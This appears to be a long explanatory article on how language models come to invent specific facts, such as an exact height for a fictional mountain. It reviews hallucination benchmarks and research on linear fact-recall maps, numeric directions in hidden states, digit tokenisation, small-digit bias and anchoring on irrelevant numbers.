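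This similarity is useful because there are more recent figures for real facts than for invented names. PhantomBench included none of the strongest models of late 2026, but many of them have been tested on AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which had 6,000 questions about real facts on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

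The firm defines its hallucination rate as the percentage of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly. No question about an invented name has a correct answer, so this definition would give the same result as PhantomBench's. With questions about real facts, some wrong answers come from things the model learned incorrectly, not from a lack of knowledge.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

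A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Of the models Artificial Analysis had tested by November, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. In an earlier version of the test, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Figures from the two versions are not directly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

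Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it counts only those the model gets no credit for. A model that answers more questions correctly is left with harder ones, and it may have learned related facts that make a wrong answer seem likely to be right. So the 59% rate doesn't estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would give Mount McKinlow a height. It does show that a leading model can still guess on more than half of the questions it gets no credit for, while others guess on a far smaller share.

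### What web search changes

These tests all measure what models do without looking anything up. Jung and Gonen think that when web search helps a chatbot decline to answer about an invented name, it is probably because the search finds nothing, which gives the model direct evidence it otherwise lacks.

They did not measure how large the effect is. In their web check of the invented names, they asked only whether the things existed, which models can answer fairly well without search, so the check doesn't show how much search would reduce invented dates, places or heights.

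Search results also depend on what the model searches for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't know what MCP stands for might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. It has then invented a meaning before searching, and the results may not correct it.

Jung and Gonen point to other limits of search. Searching for a rare term may return a few pages that don't answer the question, and the model may invent what's missing. In languages other than English, a search may find too little even about real things, which could make the model decline to answer when it shouldn't. Privacy or security concerns prevent some organisations from allowing searches, including in health care and national security, where mistakes can be especially serious.

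A search engine might also correct "Mount McKinlow" to "Mount McKinley" and return pages about that mountain. A model that misses the difference could then give McKinley's height as McKinlow's and link to a reliable source.

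## How can a model supply an attribute for an entity it has never met?

If a model gives a height for Mount McKinlow without searching the web, that height has to come from its own hidden states. Research on how models recall true facts suggests that part of the process for turning a familiar name into a correct answer could also turn an unfamiliar name into some answer.

### How a model recalls a fact

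*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes recall as two steps. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", the model's earlier layers add information about Miles Davis, including his instrument and birthplace, to the hidden state at the last token of his name. Later layers pick out the information that the relation calls for, here his instrument, and use it to predict "trumpet".

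Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one simple formula could stand in for the second step:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at an earlier layer, and o is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. W is a matrix and b is a constant list of numbers, so the formula is an affine map. W and b depend on the relation but not on the subject, so all musicians share one W and b for "plays the instrument", and all countries share another pair for "has the capital city".

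To estimate W, they measured how small changes in s altered o inside the real model and averaged the results over eight examples. They multiplied W by a fixed factor because the raw estimate understated the changes. Then they applied the map to new subjects, using only facts the model got right, and counted how often it predicted the same first token as the full model.

In GPT-J, an open base model from 2021, the two agreed more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. They agreed 88% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 6% for the chief executives of companies. GPT-J could still name dozens of chief executives correctly, so it must retrieve those names in some more complicated way. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

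They also inverted the map to find a change to the hidden state for Miles Davis that would make GPT-J continue with "guitar". The edit worked, as did similar edits for most relations, so the maps capture something the model uses and not just a pattern that is present.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the general picture. It fitted linear maps for facts about people, companies, buildings, programming languages and films, and tested them on subjects left out of the fitting. The score was the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place among all the tokens in the vocabulary. It ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, far above chance.

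### The same map applied to an invented name

The map W s + b returns an output for any hidden state s, whether or not the entity it represents exists. It therefore returns one for "Mount McKinlow" just as it does for "Mount McKinley".

We can work out roughly what that output would be. If a researcher fits the map by regression, the best constant is b = ō − W s̄, where s̄ and ō are the averages of the subject and answer states used in the fit. Putting this into the formula gives:

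predicted o = ō + W (s − s̄)

The output is the average answer state plus a correction for how this subject differs from the average one. When the subject is real, the correction encodes the fact. The earlier layers can add little to an invented name beyond what its words suggest, so the correction may be small or misleading, and the output may stay close to a typical answer. This explanation for invented names is an inference, but it is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that the maps did much worse when applied to a subject's initial representation, before the model's layers had added any information.

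In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) found linear patterns that hold even when the input has no answer. They compared a model's predictions for pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They replaced X with about 10,000 words from the model's vocabulary. A few, such as "Obama", suggest a clear answer, but most, such as "Lit", don't.

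They used half of these words to fit a linear map that predicts the model's scores for countries from its scores for cities, and the other half to test it. In a Llama 3 model, the predicted and actual country scores had a correlation of 0.89. So when a meaningless X made Paris more likely as the city, it usually made France more likely as the country. A model could therefore give an invented mountain several details that agree with one another, such as Alaska and the United States, even though none of them is based on fact.

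The maps also contained errors. In Llama 3 8B, only 42% of cities were linked most strongly to the right country. Indianapolis was linked most strongly to India, which Peng and colleagues attributed to superficial similarity. When they trained a smaller Llama 3 model on statements that someone lived in Indianapolis, the model became more likely to place that person in India.

In another case, the link from Helsinki to Finland was strong, but the model still answered Sweden because it already gave Sweden a much higher probability. The constant b in the affine map similarly makes some answers more likely whatever the subject. But this training experiment tested wrong conclusions drawn from new information, which is a different failure from answering about something that doesn't exist.

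### Do models invent more when an affine map fits well?

If affine maps help models produce unsupported answers, models should hallucinate more on relations that such a map fits well. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They reasoned that a model can easily produce a plausible answer for a well-fitted relation even if it doesn't know the subject, but that it lacks this shortcut for a badly fitted relation and is more likely to decline.

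SyntHal is a test of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects. It covers 15 of the factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues had used, with 200 subjects for each. Software combined parts of names to create names for people, companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five questions, all about superheroes.

Lu and colleagues told four small instruction-tuned models to answer the questions with "a single short phrase". Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply gave a value or declined. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

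They measured how well an affine map fits each relation using real subjects. For each real pair, such as a musician and an instrument, they took the subject's hidden state s from a middle layer and the answer's hidden state o from a layer near the end. They fitted W and b on three quarters of the pairs by minimising:

Σ ‖oᵢ − (W sᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large values in W, with λ set to 1. The penalty was necessary because each relation had fewer training pairs than a hidden state has numbers, so many different maps would have fitted them perfectly.

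They tested the map on the remaining pairs with this score:

Δcos = average of [cos(predicted o, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Δcos is how much applying the map increases the cosine, compared with leaving the subject's hidden state unchanged.

In all four models, relations with a higher Δcos tended to have higher hallucination rates:

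| Model | Correlation between Δcos and hallucination rate | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% |

Squaring the correlations shows that Δcos accounts for about a third to 70% of the variation among relations. The association stayed positive when Lu and colleagues left out any single relation, and it persisted when they adjusted for question length and for how real or fictional the names looked.

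Two of the paper's examples come from relations that the map fitted well. A model placed an invented star, Bolo-03459, in Scorpius (Δcos of 0.92 for constellations) and an invented building, Tedoso Hall, in the United States (0.94 for the countries of landmarks). Both are the sort of default answer we would expect from the formula with the averages.

A third example shows that models can invent answers without a well-fitting map. Asked who runs the invented company Dalete Systems, a model answered "Golan Vekstein", who also appears to be invented. The Δcos for chief executives was only 0.62. The model didn't pick a well-known executive, so it probably built the name from plausible parts. A model could invent an exact height in a similar way.

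The models' mistakes about real subjects followed a related pattern. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 answers that did not match the recorded ones and used a judge with web search to check whether each still named a real thing of the right type. About 81% did, and the share was higher for relations with a higher Δcos (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). Well-fitted relations tend to produce the wrong country or company, while badly fitted ones more often produce people who don't exist.

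### What SyntHal leaves open

The results are correlations, and Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for the mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and compared the fit with the models' behaviour on invented ones. They did not apply the maps to the invented subjects to see whether, for example, the constellation map turns the hidden state of Bolo-03459 into Scorpius. They also did not alter the hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

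The number of possible answers could explain much of the association. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, the landmarks lie on 5 continents and the stars belong to 31 constellations, but 287 people run the companies. A relation with few possible answers may be easier both to fit with an affine map and to guess, even if the map plays no part in the guessing.

Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for the variety of the recorded answers in six ways. Δcos still predicted the hallucination rate in five of them. The sixth adjustment used the effective number of answers, e^H, where H is the entropy of the answers. This equals the number of distinct answers if all are equally common, and is smaller if a few dominate. There, the effect of Δcos was still positive but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). The data cover only 15 relations, which is too few to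 separate the two explanations.

The link between hallucination and few possible answers also seems to conflict with Jung and Gonen's suggestion that a wider range of plausible answers leads to more hallucination. Both may be true if hallucination depends on how easily a model can produce an acceptable answer. A model can give almost any vague description of an invented device's use, or name a common country as the location of an invented building, but it has to name a particular person as a chief executive. A mountain's height has thousands of possible values, but nearly any figure in the normal range sounds acceptable.

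Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also tested two larger models and found correlations of 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion.

The instructions affected the hallucination rate more than the relation. When Lu and colleagues removed the request for a short phrase, Llama's rate fell from 20.5% to 0.1%. When they told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, all four had rates below 4%. An easily available answer seems to matter mainly when the instructions push the model towards giving one.

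None of the 15 relations has a number as its answer. Hernandez and colleagues did include the birth years and election years of presidents, and their maps agreed with GPT-J 54% and 52% of the time. But GPT-J answered only about ten examples of each correctly, and many of the years began with the same token, which makes agreement on the first token easier. Hernandez and colleagues list numerical relations among the types they had not explored.

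### Directions for numbers

Unlike countries and constellations, numbers have an order, and models seem to represent at least part of it. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in hidden states along which a numeric attribute rises. A direction here is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher can add to a hidden state in larger or smaller amounts.

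They asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known entities for each of six attributes: birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. They recorded the number the model gave and the hidden state at the last token of the name. Then they used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds the few directions most closely related to the quantity it has to predict. They measured the fit with:

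R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the number the model gave, ŷ is the prediction from the hidden state and ȳ is the average of all the model's numbers. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.

R² was 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other five attributes. The elevation questions also covered towns, such as Sondrio in Italy, so the result isn't specific to mountains.

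Heinzerling and Inui then tested whether the model uses these directions. They moved the hidden state of a name along a direction in small steps and repeated the question after each one. Llama 2 correctly gave 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. As they pushed the state further along a birth-year direction, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. For elevation, the size of the push and the height in the answer had an average rank correlation of 0.88 across 100 places they had not used to find the direction. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every larger push gave a greater height.

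The weak fit and the strong effect for elevation can both hold because R² compares different places, while the rank correlation follows a single place as its hidden state changes. The direction can reliably raise or lower the model's answer even if it doesn't predict well which places get high elevation answers.

These edits produced numbers that nothing in the training text supports. The model gave the year 1957 for Popper once the hidden state was in the corresponding position, though no fact about him makes that answer right. A large enough push even changed its answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. The experiment shows that a model can produce a specific number from a position in its hidden states without a matching fact, although an altered hidden state is not the same as the one an invented name naturally produces.

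Other researchers have found similar directions in later models. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions that compare two entities, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. A few directions predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with R² above 0.8. Pushing the second name's hidden state along the main direction flipped many of the yes-or-no answers about years, far more than a random push did. The difference was smaller for latitude, where the model's answers were not much better than chance.

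*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that two newer Llama models encoded populations less systematically than birth years. This may matter for heights, which also vary widely, from a few metres to thousands.

Being able to read a number from a direction in a model's hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses that direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They gave Llama 2 7B text such as "[name] was born in 19" and looked at its probabilities for the next digit, which gives the decade. Then they took the part of the model's hidden state for one person that lay along a chosen direction and put it into the hidden state for another person. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction should move towards the first person's decade.

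Ordinary regression found a direction that predicted the birth years very well, but swapping along it left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Adding a penalty on large values, as Lu and colleagues did, gave a direction that predicted less accurately but cut the error to 7.1. A direction chosen for its effect on the output cut it to 6.4. So the model uses a direction for birth years, but it accounts for only part of the answer.

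### Do different numbers share a direction?

A model might have a separate direction for each attribute, or a general one for "small" and "large" that it converts into years, people or metres depending on the question. Heinzerling and Inui found signs of both. In Llama 2 7B, how far they pushed along the direction for one attribute had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's answers about that attribute and 0.53 with its answers about others. In the 13B version the figures were 0.85 and 0.58, which suggests more specialised directions. Some overlap is natural because people born later also tend to die later.

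In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) examined this overlap in four Llama and Qwen models. They found that directions fitted to one attribute often predicted another, sometimes more strongly than the two are linked in the real world. A model with little information about a place's height might therefore draw on its representation of the place's size or importance.

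They also tested whether unrelated numbers in the prompt affect the answer. Before each question, they put example questions with their answers, such as the elevations of other places. After adjusting for the correct answer, they found that the model's number tended to be higher when the numbers in the examples were higher. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. The size indicated by the directions at the final question mark shifted in the same way.

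If a table of mountains has an empty cell for McKinlow's height, the model's number may therefore shift towards the average of the other heights. The shift could be especially large for McKinlow because the model has no stored height to counteract it, but Takagi and colleagues did not test invented places.

### From a direction to the height of Mount McKinlow

Every hidden state s has a position along every direction v, given by the dot product v · s, whether or not the name it represents belongs to anything. The hidden state for "Mount McKinlow" therefore has a position along any direction the model uses for elevation. The word "Mount" would probably move it towards the positions of other mountains and away from those of towns. If the later layers treat this position as they do for a real peak, the model will give a height typical of mountains.

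This account explains how a model could produce a sensible height without storing one, but it remains an inference. Heinzerling and Inui used only well-known entities, and El-Shangiti and colleagues removed entities whose attributes the model didn't know. The studies by Takagi and colleagues and by Emneby and colleagues also used real entities.

Tuomi's work on Phi-2 comes closest to a direct test. The method subtracts the hidden states of two closely matched prompts, which removes what they have in common, and converts the difference into tokens. When Phi-2 gave a height for the fictional Mount Silverhorn, Tuomi found only generic tokens for ranges of numbers. We would expect this if the model encoded roughly how high mountains are but no fact about this one. But Tuomi selected the published examples from several hundred readings, and the method can miss information that doesn't correspond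 to any token.

A better test would be to find the elevation direction using real mountains and then measure the positions of several hundred invented ones along it. Those positions would have to predict the heights the model gives, and moving an invented mountain's hidden state along the direction would have to change the model's answer. Reading off a plausible height for each mountain would not be enough, because the regression, like the affine map, returns a number for any hidden state. Even if the test succeeded, the direction might explain only the approximate size of the answer, not the exact digits.

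## Why does the model give one particular number and not another?

A model writes an exact height such as "14,237 feet" in several tokens, and each one limits those that follow.

### How models split a height into tokens

Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, treat numbers in different ways. Early Llama models and Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left and never puts a comma inside a group. McKinley's height therefore splits like this:

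| Text | One token per digit | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20310 | 2 · 0 · 3 · 1 · 0 | 203 · 10 |
| 20,310 | 2 · 0 · , · 3 · 1 · 0 | 20 · , · 310 |

Tokenizers also differ in smaller ways. The number 100 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Gemma and Qwen. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for the space in front.

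How a number is split into tokens affects how much of it the model has to output at once. With one token per digit, it can output the first digit and compute the rest later, but with larger tokens it has to output up to three digits together. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) puts the chance of randomly guessing a token of a three-digit answer at 1 in 10 when each digit is a token and 1 in 1,000 when the whole number is one token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) draws the same contrast between Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Both papers use addition as their example, but the point applies equally to a height.

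Suppose a model with one token per digit begins McKinlow's height with "1". A comma would then put the height between 1,000 and 1,999 feet, while a "4" would probably lead to something between 14,000 and 14,999. The probability of 14,237 is:

P(14,237) = P(1) × P(4 | 1) × P(, | 14) × P(2 | 14,) × P(3 | 14,2) × P(7 | 14,23) × P(stop | 14,237)

The last factor is the probability that the number ends there. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) includes this factor when calculating the probability of each whole number, because otherwise the probability of "1" would also include replies of "17".

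Greedy decoding therefore does not always produce the model's most probable number. If numbers beginning with 1 have a combined probability of 60%, but none has more than 1% on its own, greedy decoding will start with "1" even if 9,800 has a probability of 5%.

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested how much of a number a model has computed before it starts writing. They gave Llama 2 7B sequences of numbers to continue and trained probes on its hidden states at the end of each sequence. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the next number with more than 90% accuracy. For sequences with values between −1 and 1, they also predicted the average of the model's sampled answers with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 when the average of the sequence was used as the prediction.

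Their error was higher, at 0.015, for the number the model wrote under greedy decoding. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this number is harder to predict because it depends on the token-by-token process. A model might likewise settle McKinlow's approximate height first and the exact digits only while writing. But unlike a question about McKinlow, these prompts contained the numbers that the answer depended on.

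Each digit a model writes depends on more than the digits already on the page. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and increased the activity of one neuron just before the answer. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with the token "1", and the edit ended before the model processed that token, so the text was identical when the model chose the second digit. Part of the edit's effect carried over through information the model had stored at the earlier position.

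### What a model can use when it has no stored height

Before today's large models existed, Spithourakis and Riedel studied how language models predict numbers from context (*Numeracy for Language Models*, 2018). They trained small recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, on hospital records and scientific papers. Language models of the time usually treated each common number as a separate word and all rare numbers as one "unknown" word. Spithourakis and Riedel's models instead predicted first whether the next token was a number, and then which number.

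They tried several ways of choosing the number. One was to write it digit by digit. Another was to place a mixture of bell curves along the number line:

q(v) = Σ πₖ N(v; μₖ, σₖ²)

Each N is a bell curve with centre μₖ and width σₖ, and the context sets the weights πₖ. A sentence about a patient's age can then make all plausible ages more probable, including some that never appeared in the training text.

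On the hospital records, always guessing the median number gave a median error of 52%. Writing digit by digit reduced it to 18%, and the bell curves to 14%. On the scientific papers, the digit-by-digit method did better than the bell curves, with an error of 52% compared with 90%. So context can narrow down a number considerably, but how well this works depends on the kind of text.

Large models can get similar expectations from a label alone. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave models numerical examples that fitted two different relations equally well, so only the variable names could indicate which applied. In all 25 tasks, the models' predictions typically followed the names, and they reversed when the names were swapped. With anonymous names, the models showed almost no preference. The word "height" could guide a guess about McKinlow in the same way.

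Guesses of a typical value can also look more accurate than they are. *Learning Chain Of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and even Literals* (2026) reports that, for most numerical attributes in a database, the average of a model's predictions was close to the true average. A model that gave every mountain the average height would match the true average exactly but be wrong about nearly every mountain.

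*The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) has the closest test to guessing an unknown mountain's height. It asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the elevation of points in Austria, giving only their coordinates. The training text probably states the elevation of few of those points. The models tended to guess too low, and some errors were much larger than the average. Coordinates still give a model more information than the name "McKinlow" does, because they identify a real place and the model may know roughly where the Alps are.

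The unit matters as well, because a round figure in feet, such as 14,200, becomes 4,328 in metres. If a model had one estimate of McKinlow's height and converted it, its answers in feet and metres should agree. If it used a separate range of familiar figures for each unit, they might not. None of these studies compared the two.

Models also tend to favor particular numbers. Ansari calculated the probabilities that 18 families of open-weight models gave to each number when asked for a random one. Instruction tuning made these probabilities less even in all 15 families where a comparison was possible. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, with its reply already begun as "Answer:", the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10, whereas base models chose them about as often as other numbers.

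In other tasks, models strongly prefer round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models without web search for investment advice and found that 89–100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. The two results probably reflect people's expectations that a random number should look random and that an investment plan will usually have round percentages. A model may therefore avoid round heights because published heights are rarely round.

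### Do models prefer small digits?

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that begin with digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked whether language models learn this imbalance and whether it causes errors. They first examined Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found that its digits followed the law closely.

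They then gave six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters seven kinds of arithmetic problem, including multiplication, roots and number sequences, with more than 1,000 examples of each. Every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so an unbiased model would use each digit about 10% of the time. All six models overused small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were clearly too rare.

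The imbalance was stronger among the digits the models got wrong. For each incorrect answer, Shao and colleagues recorded the first digit that differed from the correct one. In Mistral, these digits followed Benford's law closely. They left Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 out of this analysis because those models write several digits in one token.

To find the source of the preference for small digits, Shao and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into token probabilities, a method called the logit lens. The preference appeared mainly in the last layers, where it was linked to the feed-forward networks, which process each token's hidden state separately, and hardly at all to the attention heads. Many neurons in these networks favour a particular digit. The researchers added up these preferences across the model and found a correlation of 0.949 with how often each digit occurs in the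 training text.

They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models on four kinds of problem, and the share of 1s always fell. For Mistral on roots it fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but for Gemma 2 9B on equations it fell only from 11.04% to 10.98%. Between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

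Other answers changed from right to wrong, so overall accuracy rose or fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The changed answers show that the neurons influence which digits a model writes. They are weaker evidence that the neurons cause many of its mistakes, since switching off random neurons might also have corrected a few answers. Shao and colleagues also say they have not shown that the training text causes the preference, which would require training models on different text.

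A preference for small digits could affect McKinlow's height, because the model has no stored figure to outweigh it. But a height in feet beginning with 1 would not be evidence of that preference, since every mountain between 10,000 and 19,999 feet has one, and a model with a good sense of typical mountain heights would produce the same digit. Asking in metres would help to separate the two explanations, because the same mountains are about 3,050 to 6,100 metres tall, so their heights begin with 3, 4, 5 or 6.

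### Mount Bartle Frere's two heights

Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, has two published heights. The older is 1,622 metres. A GPS survey in 2016 gave 1,611 metres, but some government websites still listed the old height more than eight years later.

Around the start of 2025, a blogger gave several OpenAI models the text "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-2 XL, from 2019, continued with "about 1,000 metres". GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, wrote "1," and then gave the token "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" 23.68%. It had evidently learned both heights. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave the two heights probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. In 500 trials, it answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres six times.

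The blogger then put "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the same text. GPT-4o's probability for "622" rose to 67.9%, and "611" fell to 32.1%. The odds of the old height, 1,622, against the new one, 1,611, rose from about 1 to 140 to about 2 to 1, a roughly 300-fold increase. ChatGPT gave the wrong height and added that it matched the bank balance perfectly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered 1,611 with that sentence in the prompt, but gave 1,622 when asked for a table of Australian states and their highest elevations.

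The case shows that a model can hold two competing values for one fact, and that an irrelevant detail can determine which one it writes. It doesn't show what happens with an invented mountain, for which the model has learned no height. The balance matched one of the two learned heights, so the sentence may have worked only because it made that value more probable. A balance of $1,637 might have had no effect. GPT-2 XL's round figure may be a closer parallel to McKinlow, if that model had never learned the mountain's height.

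### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

An earlier number can pull a later estimate toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested language models for it with 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs. They asked each question 100 times on its own and 100 times after a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114," and told the models that they could not refuse to answer. They counted a question as anchored if the difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant and averaged more than 20%.

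By this measure, the irrelevant number affected 67.5% of the questions for Llama 3.2 1B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5% for a large Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering. Larger models were generally less affected.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the effect inside four Qwen and Llama models. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, with the irrelevant number as one of nine options. For each question they calculated:

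m = score of the correct option − score of the option matching the irrelevant number

Owusu and colleagues compared m with its value when a string of Xs replaced the number. On average, m was lower with the number present in every model, so the irrelevant number had become a stronger alternative to the correct one. High and low numbers had their effect through largely the same connections between the models' components. Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with low confidence were easily swayed even when their answers were accurate. A model guessing McKinlow's height would presumably be easy to sway too, unless it was confident in its guess.

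Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models with numbers from a supposed random-number generator. One was 1.5 times the true answer and the other was the true answer divided by 1.5. The size of the effect was:

index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved fully in proportion to them. Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, which means an estimate about 2.2 times as large after the high number as after the low one. The index was 0.04 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and also small for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

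These low figures may not apply to questions about invented things. All the questions had true answers, and a model that can recall the answer need not rely on a random number. Jhang found in preliminary checks that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for a proper test of anchoring. Repeating the experiment with invented mountains would avoid this problem, because there would be no true heights to recall.

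Numbers in the prompt are sometimes relevant. If the prompt is a table of real mountains, it could be sensible for their heights to shift the model's guess.

### Why an exact figure is no sign of knowledge

A language model may give an exact height, such as "14,237 feet", simply because heights are usually written that way. Such a figure sounds like a measurement rather than an estimate such as "about 14,000 feet", so people often take it as a sign that someone has looked it up.

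*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of that usual form. Asked about the world's tallest mountain, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Everest is 8,849 metres (29,029 feet) tall. The training document that most influenced this answer gave 8,848 metres (29,029 feet). Both heights have four digits in metres and five in feet, like most heights in reference works. The model's two figures don't quite agree, since 8,849 metres is about 29,032 feet. It may have combined a newer height in metres with an older one in feet, so even for Everest, exact digits did not mean that the model had a single consistent measurement.

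When a model has no stored height, it can still write one in the usual form by filling in the digits. Suppose it has written "14," and assigns the same probability to each of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings. The reader will see a height given to the exact foot, although the other 999 endings were just as likely.

Different answers to the same question would reveal this kind of guess, but an answer that repeats can also be a guess. The tuned Gemma model in Ansari's tests gave 17 almost every time, although no number was more correct than the others.

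Asking for a range is not a reliable check either. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave models estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and asked for ranges that would contain the true answer 99% of the time. They did so only about 65% of the time. The models were small commercial ones from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer models may do better.

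GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it was asked for 99%. Ranges that Epstein and colleagues built from its token probabilities contained the answer 85% and 90% of the time. The probabilities therefore held information about the model's uncertainty that its written ranges left out. For McKinlow, the probabilities could show that a model was choosing among many heights, but no range could be right because McKinlow doesn't exist and has no height.

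## What changes when the invented name resembles a real one?

"Mount McKinlow" differs from "Mount McKinley" by two letters. The familiar-looking name could make a model more likely to give a height, which would raise P(answers) in the earlier split of an answer's probability into three factors. The resemblance could also pull the height towards 20,310 feet, the height of the real mountain, which would raise P(20,310 | number).

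A resemblance to a real name could make a model more likely to answer, or make it give the real mountain's height, and either could happen without the other. A model might take McKinlow for some minor peak and answer 9,400 feet, a figure unrelated to McKinley. Another might decline as often as it does for any invented mountain, but give McKinley's 20,310 feet whenever it does answer. A hallucination rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts answers without comparing them with McKinley's height.

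### Shared tokens and similar hidden states

A tokeniser might split the two names into "Mc", "Kin", "low" and "Mc", "Kin", "ley". Hidden states depend only on the text so far, so "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" and the same question about McKinley would produce identical states up to "Kin". Few famous mountains have names that begin this way, so the model may already have started to add information about McKinley. The token "low" is the first to differ, but later tokens can still draw on the states before it. If the tokeniser has a single token for "McKinley", the two names diverge earlier and share fewer hidden states.

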